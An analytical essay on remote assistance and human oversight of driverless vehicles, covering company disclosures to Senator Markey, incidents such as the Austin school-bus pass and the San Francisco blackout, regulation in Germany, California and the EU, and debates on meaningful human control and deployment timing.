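In February 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora's reply, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and the other six letters describe broadly the same procedure:

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as a lorry unloading across its lane. It slows or stops and sends a request, sometimes with a plan of its own.
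2. The request goes to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the vehicle's sensors.
4. The agent answers a question, approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another path.
5. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. If no answer comes or the connection fails, the ADS carries on alone or seeks a minimal risk condition.

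Zoox's staff can see and hear what the ADS does, and can also see its planned next actions. Motional's staff see only the outside of the vehicle. Waymo gives its agents live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

The ADS steers and brakes during remote assistance, with two exceptions. Tesla's staff may take direct control as a last resort if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents have a tool to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used this tool outside training.

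### Why a distant person cannot prevent a collision

The median one-way delay between a Waymo vehicle and an American operations centre is about 150 milliseconds, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Someone braking remotely would face this delay twice, once while the image arrives and once while the command returns.

Suppose a cyclist appears 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car can brake at 7 m/s². The ADS needs half a second to react, and a person needs one second. Waymo does not use remote drivers, so two rows of the table apply its delays to a hypothetical remote driver.

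| Who responds | Time before braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADS | 0.5 s | Stops about 4 m short |
| Driver in the car | 1.0 s | Hits the cyclist at 22 km/h |
| Remote driver in the same country | 1.3 s | Hits the cyclist at 35 km/h |
| Remote driver abroad | 1.5 s | Hits the cyclist at 42 km/h |
| Remote assistant | Several seconds | Car reaches the cyclist after 1.8 s, still at 50 km/h |

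A faster network would barely speed up remote assistance, because assigning the request, understanding the scene and entering an answer take most of the time. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If the software makes a mistake with high confidence, as Avride's did, it doesn't send a request.

If a vehicle is already stopped, waiting five seconds for remote help adds only five seconds to the trip. Low speed also makes direct remote control more defensible. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a remote driver with a total delay of 1.3 seconds could stop the car within about 7 metres, although Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay.

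The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticises Waymo because the delay on its overseas link is two-thirds longer than on its domestic one. That difference would matter a great deal for remote driving, but the overseas link adds only about a fifth of a second to an answer that takes several seconds.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A car can also do harm after a collision, before anyone has assessed the scene. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision with a pedestrian underneath it. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and reaching about 7 mph.

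If the car sped up and slowed down evenly, that movement took about four seconds. In that time, a remote agent would have had to receive the video, recognise that somebody was under the car and send a command to stop. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after similar crashes. Cruise lost its permit and eventually ceased operations because of the accident, according to the Reuters report *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), published in Cyprus Mail.

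After an autonomous vehicle hits a person, it is safer for it to stay where it is until someone has checked the scene. A stopped car may block traffic or be hit from behind, but pulling over can kill a person trapped underneath. The Waymo that hit a girl in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

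The general rule in Waymo's letter to Markey is less reassuring. After detecting a collision, the ADS is "designed to pull over with or without this confirmation", and the letter mentions no exception for a person who may be under the car. The Santa Monica car evidently did not follow that rule mechanically, so Waymo may have such an exception, and if it does, it should say what it is.

### The wrong answer in Austin

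The Austin case is a better test of remote assistance because the car was stationary and the agent had time. At about 7:55 am, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

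The NTSB has not published what the agent saw. A network delay of a fraction of a second cannot explain the agent's answer, because the signals had been on since before the Waymo stopped. A still image taken between flashes of the lamps might explain it, though the stop arms should still have been visible. The traffic may also have misled the agent, since drivers passing a bus without slowing suggest that its signals are off.

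Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence. The agent worked in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines.

The question was badly framed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or only that the agent saw no signals. The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. "Are the stop arms out: yes, no or can't tell?" would have been clearer. So would "May I pass this school bus?", because it makes the consequence of the answer clear.

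Waymo also evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time. Both measures are reasonable, but an agent under time pressure has less reason to double-check.

### Should the car have believed the agent?

The car had stopped, so it had presumably detected some evidence of a loading bus. Suppose, using invented figures, that it estimated a 90 per cent probability that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 19 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so the answer cuts the odds to 9 to 19, which still leaves a 32 per cent chance that children are boarding.

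Whether the car should drive on depends on how bad each mistake would be. Waiting needlessly wastes perhaps a minute, whereas passing a loading bus can kill a child. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad, the car should move only when the odds that the bus is loading fall below 1 to 100. For a single "No" to lower the odds that far, agents would have to be wrong less than about once in 900 answers. Even if the car had initially estimated only a 20 per cent chance that the bus was loading, it should have stayed where it was, because the answer would have lowered the odds only to 1 to 76.

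The car should have waited, asked a second agent or moved only after its own sensors showed that the stop arms had folded away. Waymo could hold a car whenever an agent answers "Yes" but require more than a single "No" to release it. Some cars would then stay stuck behind parked buses until somebody checked again.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles do not simply obey bad advice. His office says the Austin case casts doubt on that, and the office is right, although the companies' claim holds for errors that a car's sensors can detect. In a video Waymo cites, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. In Austin, the road past the bus was clear, and the only danger was that a child might step into it. The car had requested help because its reading of the bus's signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

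Waymo's car stopped, asked a trained company employee for permission and received it before passing the bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus without such permission, though Waymo can fairly point out that its car was the first to stop.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

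*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 pm. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo, summarizing a *Fast Company* investigation, reports that Waymos stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. If most of the long stops were at dark signals, Waymos made roughly one such stop for every four or five successful crossings.

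Reports differ on the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed, and that there were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections. It also says Waymo admitted that the system was overwhelmed. The backlog is the better-supported explanation, because a car with no connection could not have added a request to the queue. Poor coverage may still have made things worse, since live video needs a lot of bandwidth.

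Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at a time. If each of the 2,500 cars it then had needed an agent 1 per cent of the time, an average of 25 agents would be busy, and the fleet would rarely need more than 40 if the requests were independent. If a power cut raised the figure to 10 per cent for 800 cars in one city, those cars alone would need 80 agents. Staffing that is generous on ordinary days can therefore fall short within minutes when one event confuses many cars.

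The cars also blocked one another. According to a legal analysis from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo told its fleet to park and sent the cars back to depots in waves. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in deployment. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, it is now revising that step and giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. These changes should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but they won't help with every mass stoppage. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after fireworks in the Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*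 (2026).

Experts drew opposite lessons from the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a network and that less human interference would be safer. His argument is reasonable for dark traffic lights, where Waymo's cars already had a sound rule to follow, but weaker where they have no such rule. For freeway roadworks, Waymo itself has opted for more human involvement, with a June 2026 recall remedy that allows more remote assistance when a car enters a construction zone, according to NHTSA (2026).

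### What the companies disclose

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its vehicles receive help. They were more open about where their staff work and what they may do. The delays in this table come from the letters and from follow-up answers to his office:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
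| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only by a 2 mph prompt | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo declined to give its ratio of staff to vehicles, calling it confidential, but in February it published figures of about 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles. Half of the agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. American staff handle the most complex cases, such as collisions.

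Training varies widely between companies. Motional's takes about 60 days. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and found that it followed industry best practice. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Because agents handle short, separate requests, they should lose less vigilance than supervising drivers do, but nobody has published the error rates needed to confirm this.

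Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, and usually resolves the question before an agent replies. That is a reasonable objection, but it does not justify withholding the number of answers that changed what a car did, or the share that were wrong. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week in February. If its cars acted on one answer every 100 miles and agents were right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 40 answers a week would still be wrong.

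Only Motional told Markey directly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. According to Markey's office, Motional's vehicles typically still have a human supervisor on board.

### Rules in Germany, California and the UN

Since 2021, German law has assigned this work to a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres without having to watch it continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and seek a minimal risk condition instead. The ordinance that followed in 2022 required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

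The Austin case illustrates why it is better to have a person approve a proposed manoeuvre than confirm a fact. The duty to refuse might not have helped there, because the car would have detected nobody in its path. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance in force since December 2025 that permits it in approved areas for a five-year trial.

California's rules for driverless vehicles require a communication link and training for remote operators. Since July 2026 state law has also required companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and, when officials close off an area, to direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The law addresses a failure during the blackout, when officials struggled to reach Waymo, but it sets no standard for how accurate an agent's answers must be. In December 2025 the state's motor vehicle department said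 it was also writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of "safety, accountability and responsiveness".

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group for the UN rules adopted in June 2026 listed remote assistance among the topics that the first versions do not address. A proposal for the accompanying guidance would let manufacturers use remote intervention to follow police instructions, such as an order to move out of the way. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, but Markey's office said he was working on legislation.

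### An attacker on the link

A remote link gives attackers another way to influence a vehicle. The companies say they encrypt or otherwise secure it, and most describe strong login checks for staff. Aurora adds that its trucks accept no remote steering or braking commands, so an intruder could not drive one. Tesla's design carries more risk because its vehicles accept such commands, though only from a standstill and at low speed.

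False answers remain a danger even if remote control is banned. An intruder using an agent's account, or a dishonest agent, could tell a stopped car that a school bus has no active signals. Encryption protects that message from tampering but does not check whether it is true. An attacker could also block the network or provoke many cars into asking for help at once, leaving them stopped in junctions.

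The defences against honest mistakes would also work against intruders. If a car needs two independent answers before it passes a possible school bus, one stolen account is not enough to move it. Companies could also limit how many stopped vehicles a single account can release in a minute, which would slow an intruder without hindering an agent who handles one request at a time.

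## How much a vehicle may decide without human control

In Tempe an operator failed to intervene when a car was about to hit a pedestrian, and in Austin a remote agent sent a waiting robotaxi past a school bus that was picking up children. Human control makes driving safer only if the person has enough time and information to make the decision. A driverless vehicle therefore has to brake and steer by itself, but people can still decide where it drives, when it moves again after a crash, which software it runs and how much risk it may impose on others.

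### The case for human oversight

The argument for keeping a person in control has four premises:

1. Automated systems fail in ways that their developers did not foresee.
2. A person would recognise many of these failures.
3. That person can act in time.
4. Somebody must answer for the outcome.

Evidence supports the premise that autonomous vehicles can fail in ways their developers did not foresee. Waymo did not expect a change to its prediction software to make its cars drive past school buses, and engineers following ISO 21448 assume that some dangerous scenarios are still unknown.

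People would also recognise many of these failures, such as a car driving between the cones of a closed lane. But people are less reliable when a scene is hard for anyone to judge. For example, five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin, and a person cannot see how deep floodwater is either.

Whether a person can intervene in time depends on the decision. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 27 metres from a cyclist, must start braking at 7 m/s² within 0.95 seconds to avoid hitting the cyclist. If a supervisor waits half a second to see whether the car will brake, and then needs a second to react, the car hits the cyclist at 37 km/h. But a person deciding whether a stopped car may pass a bus can take a minute.

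Somebody must be responsible for a crash even if nobody could have prevented it in the last second. That person need not be in the car, because other people chose the braking software, accepted the test results and put the car on the road. *Automated Driving Roles* shows that lawmakers assign this responsibility differently. Sweden requires a company running a trial to have an approved individual responsible for complying with the permit. Texas treats the engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator but generally sends traffic citations to the owner or the company authorised to run the service. Australia has proposed a personal duty of due diligence for executives.

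Developers can overlook an error, and somebody can be answerable for it, even when nobody had time to intervene. In such cases, the argument for human oversight supports decisions that people can make with more time, such as lowering the speed near schools or withdrawing a faulty software release. It does not support putting a supervisor in the driver's seat, because a supervisor who could not have acted in time would only be there to take the blame.

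### Article 14 and a car with one second to brake

Article 14 of the AI Act turns much of this argument into a legal requirement. Because of the exception for vehicles, it does not bind car makers directly, but the Commission must take it into account in some future vehicle rules.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight should reduce risks, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), those requirements include risk management, data governance, accuracy and robustness.

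The people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override it;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities help little in the 0.95 seconds before the car must brake. A fleet manager who knows that the software detects cyclists poorly in low sun can keep the cars in the depot at dusk, but that knowledge does not help once a cyclist appears. To override the software, a supervisor has to notice that the car is not braking, which uses up the time she needs to brake. Pressing a stop button takes at least as long as pressing a pedal. If the button starts an orderly stop at the roadside instead of emergency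 braking, the car will stop even later.

Knowing about automation bias does not remove it, as the crashes in Trent Victor's track experiment showed. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility for countering this bias unequally between the provider of a system and the deployer who uses it. A car's manufacturer has far more influence than its owner, because the manufacturer designs the warnings and the driver monitoring.

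Article 14 requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and it lets the provider build them into the system. A separate emergency-braking system, a lower speed limit near schools and a command that recalls the whole fleet could all count. The article could also be read so strictly that no driverless car can comply, but the broader reading fits its purpose better, since making a car wait for human approval before braking would increase the risk that oversight is supposed to reduce.

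Article 14 sets no response time or success rate, so a manufacturer could install a stop button that nobody can press in time and claim that it provides human oversight. The Commission's vehicle rules could require manufacturers to name the errors each oversight measure should catch, and to show in tests that it catches them soon enough.

### Meaningful human control

In debates over autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" to mean more than having a person press a button. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the term a philosophical definition that does not require anyone to be present when the system acts. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

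The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter for them, even when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a car that stops for school buses only because the vehicle in front has stopped is not tracking the children's safety, and it will not stop when there is no vehicle in front.

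The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The condition fails if this knowledge is split between different people. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the system's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and the commanders who do feel responsible overestimate the system. A car company could create the same split between its engineers and its safety drivers.

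Aviation shows how people can exercise control before an emergency. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots normally defer to an automatic avoidance system, although they may override it in certain cases. Pilots are partly responsible for checking beforehand that the system will let them act as they should, and they rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. Robotaxi passengers cannot check the vehicle's system, so that duty falls on the company and its regulator.

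Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a car's software should follow all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them. They add that engineers can change the road instead of the car. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a separate lane that cyclists cannot enter. If a driver shares the task, designers also have to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part. For emergencies, the results of later takeover studies are discouraging.

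One objection is that the definition does not settle whose reasons count. A late passenger has a reason to want the car to speed, while a resident has a reason to want it to slow down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that choice to the norms of each setting. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it more easily.

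The conditions also do not guarantee safety. If a company knowingly programmed its taxis to speed past schools, the taxis would respond to its reasons and the decision would be traceable to people who understood it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour. They also say that designers may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond, which brings back the question of acceptable risk.

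Trained models raise a further doubt. An engineer can learn from test results and a safety case how often a model misses a snow-covered sign, but nobody can know in advance how it will fail in a scenario nobody has thought of. Tracing can still identify who decided to run the car despite that uncertainty.

Later work has tried to make the account practical for driving. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars that switch between human and automated driving. They sorted the people and reasons that should influence such a car, from a driver's immediate intention to society's traffic rules. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties for designers. The most useful for driving is that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, a company could not blame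 a safety driver for a sudden swerve that left her no time to react.

### Who should decide what

Matching responsibility to ability means dividing up the decisions, because each one allows a different amount of time and needs different knowledge.

| Decision | Time available | Who can usefully decide | Role of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking and steering | Up to a few seconds | The vehicle | The company tests it; an attentive driver, if there is one, adds some protection |
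| Manoeuvres, such as passing a parked lorry | Seconds when moving, minutes when stopped | The vehicle when moving; remote staff may approve its plan when stopped | The vehicle refuses a plan if its sensors detect danger |
| Leaving the design domain | Seconds in sudden fog, months for a planned expansion | The vehicle stops or hands over; the regulator approves a larger domain | The company supplies evidence; staff do not waive limits during a trip |
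| Resuming after a crash | Minutes | A person who has checked around and under the vehicle | The vehicle stays still until then |
| Accepting a software update | Days to months | The company, with an outside reviewer for changes that affect safety | The regulator can stop the release |
| Setting the acceptable risk | Months to years | Legislators and regulators | Companies and the public give evidence |

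EU approval rules already follow part of this division. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, they allow an on-board or remote operator to request a stop or confirm certain low-speed manoeuvres while the ADS keeps driving. Japan requires some services to designate a person who can go to the scene of a crash. This is sensible because a camera may not show whether somebody is trapped under the car.

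Owners and passengers cannot usefully decide whether to accept a software update. An owner who taps "install" cannot know that a change to the prediction software will affect how the car behaves near school buses. The engineers may not know either, which is another reason to install updates in stages. An outside reviewer should check which parts of the safety case the update affects and whether the company has retested them, but does not need to read every line of code.

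Companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, because they gain from an earlier launch while pedestrians and cyclists carry part of the risk. Waymo applies its own criteria before each release, and regulators often learn of a problem afterwards.

### Harm that nobody can avoid

A vehicle that brakes by itself may also face a situation in which every option hurts somebody. The German transport minister appointed a commission to consider this and other questions in 2016. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In its report, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set out 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable harm:

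- Rule 7 puts human life first. The vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 says that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

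The commission uses a comparison with vaccination to reconcile the ban on offsetting with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so everyone has reason to accept it. Similarly, software may minimise injuries if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure" before anyone knows who will be in danger.

Taken literally, that test is too strict. It would rule out Waymo's software because the company's reported safety gains are larger for pedestrians than for motorcyclists. A better test is that no group's risk should rise. That would still rule out software that protects passengers by endangering cyclists.

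The commission also discusses a driver on a hillside road who can either go over a cliff or risk killing children ahead. A human driver could choose to sacrifice himself, but in an automated car a programmer would have made that choice for him. The commission says the occupant has no duty to sacrifice himself, yet it says those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved. The children are arguably uninvolved, so the two principles conflict. Members failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

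These dilemmas matter less in practice than their fame suggests. The commission says that vehicles do not yet have the information to compare possible accidents reliably. Its more useful advice is to prevent dilemmas by driving defensively, and a car that slows down beside a queue outside a school will face fewer of them. Under the rules, a vehicle must also reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency, and designers should virtually eliminate abrupt handovers to the driver. The commission therefore left last-second decisions to the vehicle, although it was generally wary of giving up human control.

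The German government responded with an action plan, Bundesregierung (2017), two months later. The 2021 law on driverless vehicles made parts of Rules 7 and 9 binding. It requires the vehicles' accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics.

### The cost of waiting

Approval and review take time, and people die in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for better evidence. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents a model that estimates these deaths by projecting road fatalities over several decades as automated cars spread and improve.

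RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, sales begin in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Across all 500 scenarios, the early start always saved more lives in the long term. It also saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75 per cent safer, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

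The result depends heavily on how cars improve. RAND assumes that they learn mainly by driving, so in the early scenario they are nearly perfect five years before the late scenario begins.

A smaller, invented example shows why this matters. Human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on some set of roads. Automated cars could replace them now and would cause 90 deaths in the first year, with the number falling by a fixed percentage each year after that. Alternatively, a regulator could wait five years while developers improve the cars through testing. The table gives total deaths over ten years:

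| Yearly improvement once on the road | Start now | Wait; testing cuts the first-year figure to 50 | Wait; testing cuts it only to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 823 | 740 | 836 |
| 5% | 722 | 726 | 817 |
| 10% | 586 | 705 | 787 |

If cars improve by 10 per cent a year on the road, deploying them now is clearly better than waiting. Waiting is better if they improve by only 2 per cent a year and testing can nearly halve the risk in the meantime, but Kalra and Groves considered such rapid progress implausible without widespread deployment.

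Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that. Its cars had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance that American drivers cover in little more than a minute. A company can evidently make large safety gains with a small fleet, simulation and test drivers. But those results come from city streets and are weak evidence about deaths. Waymo also had to put driverless cars on public roads to get those results, so they support a limited early start better than a mass launch or a long ban.

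A cyclist who shares the road with early autonomous vehicles has not consented to the risk they pose in exchange for safer cars later. This objection has some force, because she cannot avoid the cars and may never ride in one. But she did not consent to human drivers either, and a ban would lead to more deaths among people who had not agreed to it. A democratic decision is the best available substitute for individual consent. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also holds that trade-offs between safety and freedom should be decided democratically, and it opposes forcing people to use automated cars merely because they are safer.

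A stronger objection concerns how risk is distributed. Total deaths can fall while pedestrian deaths rise, and people who die in the first year cannot benefit from later improvements. A regulator could meet this objection by requiring separate safety evidence for pedestrians, cyclists and other exposed groups before launch.

A loss of public trust can also reverse the result. Suppose cars start now and improve by 10 per cent a year, but an outcry after a crash takes them off the road for five years from the start of the third year. If they then return no safer than when they stopped, the ten-year total is 869 deaths, compared with 705 for waiting until testing had brought the first-year figure down to 50. Kalra herself said that a backlash could bring the industry to a halt, and that the right time to introduce the cars is probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly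 perfect.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and said this did not influence the research. The assumptions about learning are a better reason for caution than the family connection, because anyone can change them in the model and see how the results change.

### Supervision, limited permission or audit

Regulators can choose between three broad ways of keeping control, or combine them.

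Mandatory supervision requires an attentive person in every car. It suits prototypes, because frequent errors keep the operator alert and developers learn from each intervention what to fix. It becomes less effective as the software improves, since people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. If a regulator required it permanently, companies would have to pay a supervisor in every taxi, even though supervision does not protect against the fastest errors.

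Under graded permission, a regulator allows driving on particular roads, at particular speeds and in particular weather as evidence accumulates. It can also withdraw these permissions one at a time, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets. This limits the harm from unforeseen errors and lets a company keep a service that works. But some hazards occur throughout a domain. School buses, for example, use ordinary city streets, so a regulator would have to restrict driving by time of day as well as by road.

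The third option is driverless operation under independent audit, with a regulator that can suspend it. Parts of this system exist. France requires an accredited outside body to assess an operator's safety file, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows the authorities to vary, suspend or withdraw a company's authorisation, although that regime has not yet started. Britain also plans for inspectors to investigate incidents to find safety failings without assigning blame, which should make companies more willing to share what they know.

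An auditor depends on the company's data, and a power to suspend a fleet is useful only if the regulator uses it quickly. Waymo's fleet drove 17 million miles a month in early 2026. If an update caused one extra serious injury every 5 million miles, a fleet driving that much would cause an expected 3.4 extra serious injuries in a month, or about 0.3 if the regulator suspended it after three days.

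A suspension can also cover only part of a service. When Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving during school-bus hours, a regulator with the power to suspend driving for those hours alone would have had a proportionate response.

The best arrangement combines all three. A company would supervise its cars when it enters a new domain, run them without drivers once an outside reviewer accepts the evidence, and lose permission for that domain if serious errors recur. The regulator should publish the conditions for suspension in advance, such as a second violation of the same kind after the company has reported a fix. That would make it harder for a company to put off suspension by promising another update, or for officials to overreact to a single widely reported crash. A suspension order should let cars finish their trips or park, because thousands of robotaxis stopping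 where they are could block ambulances and fire engines.
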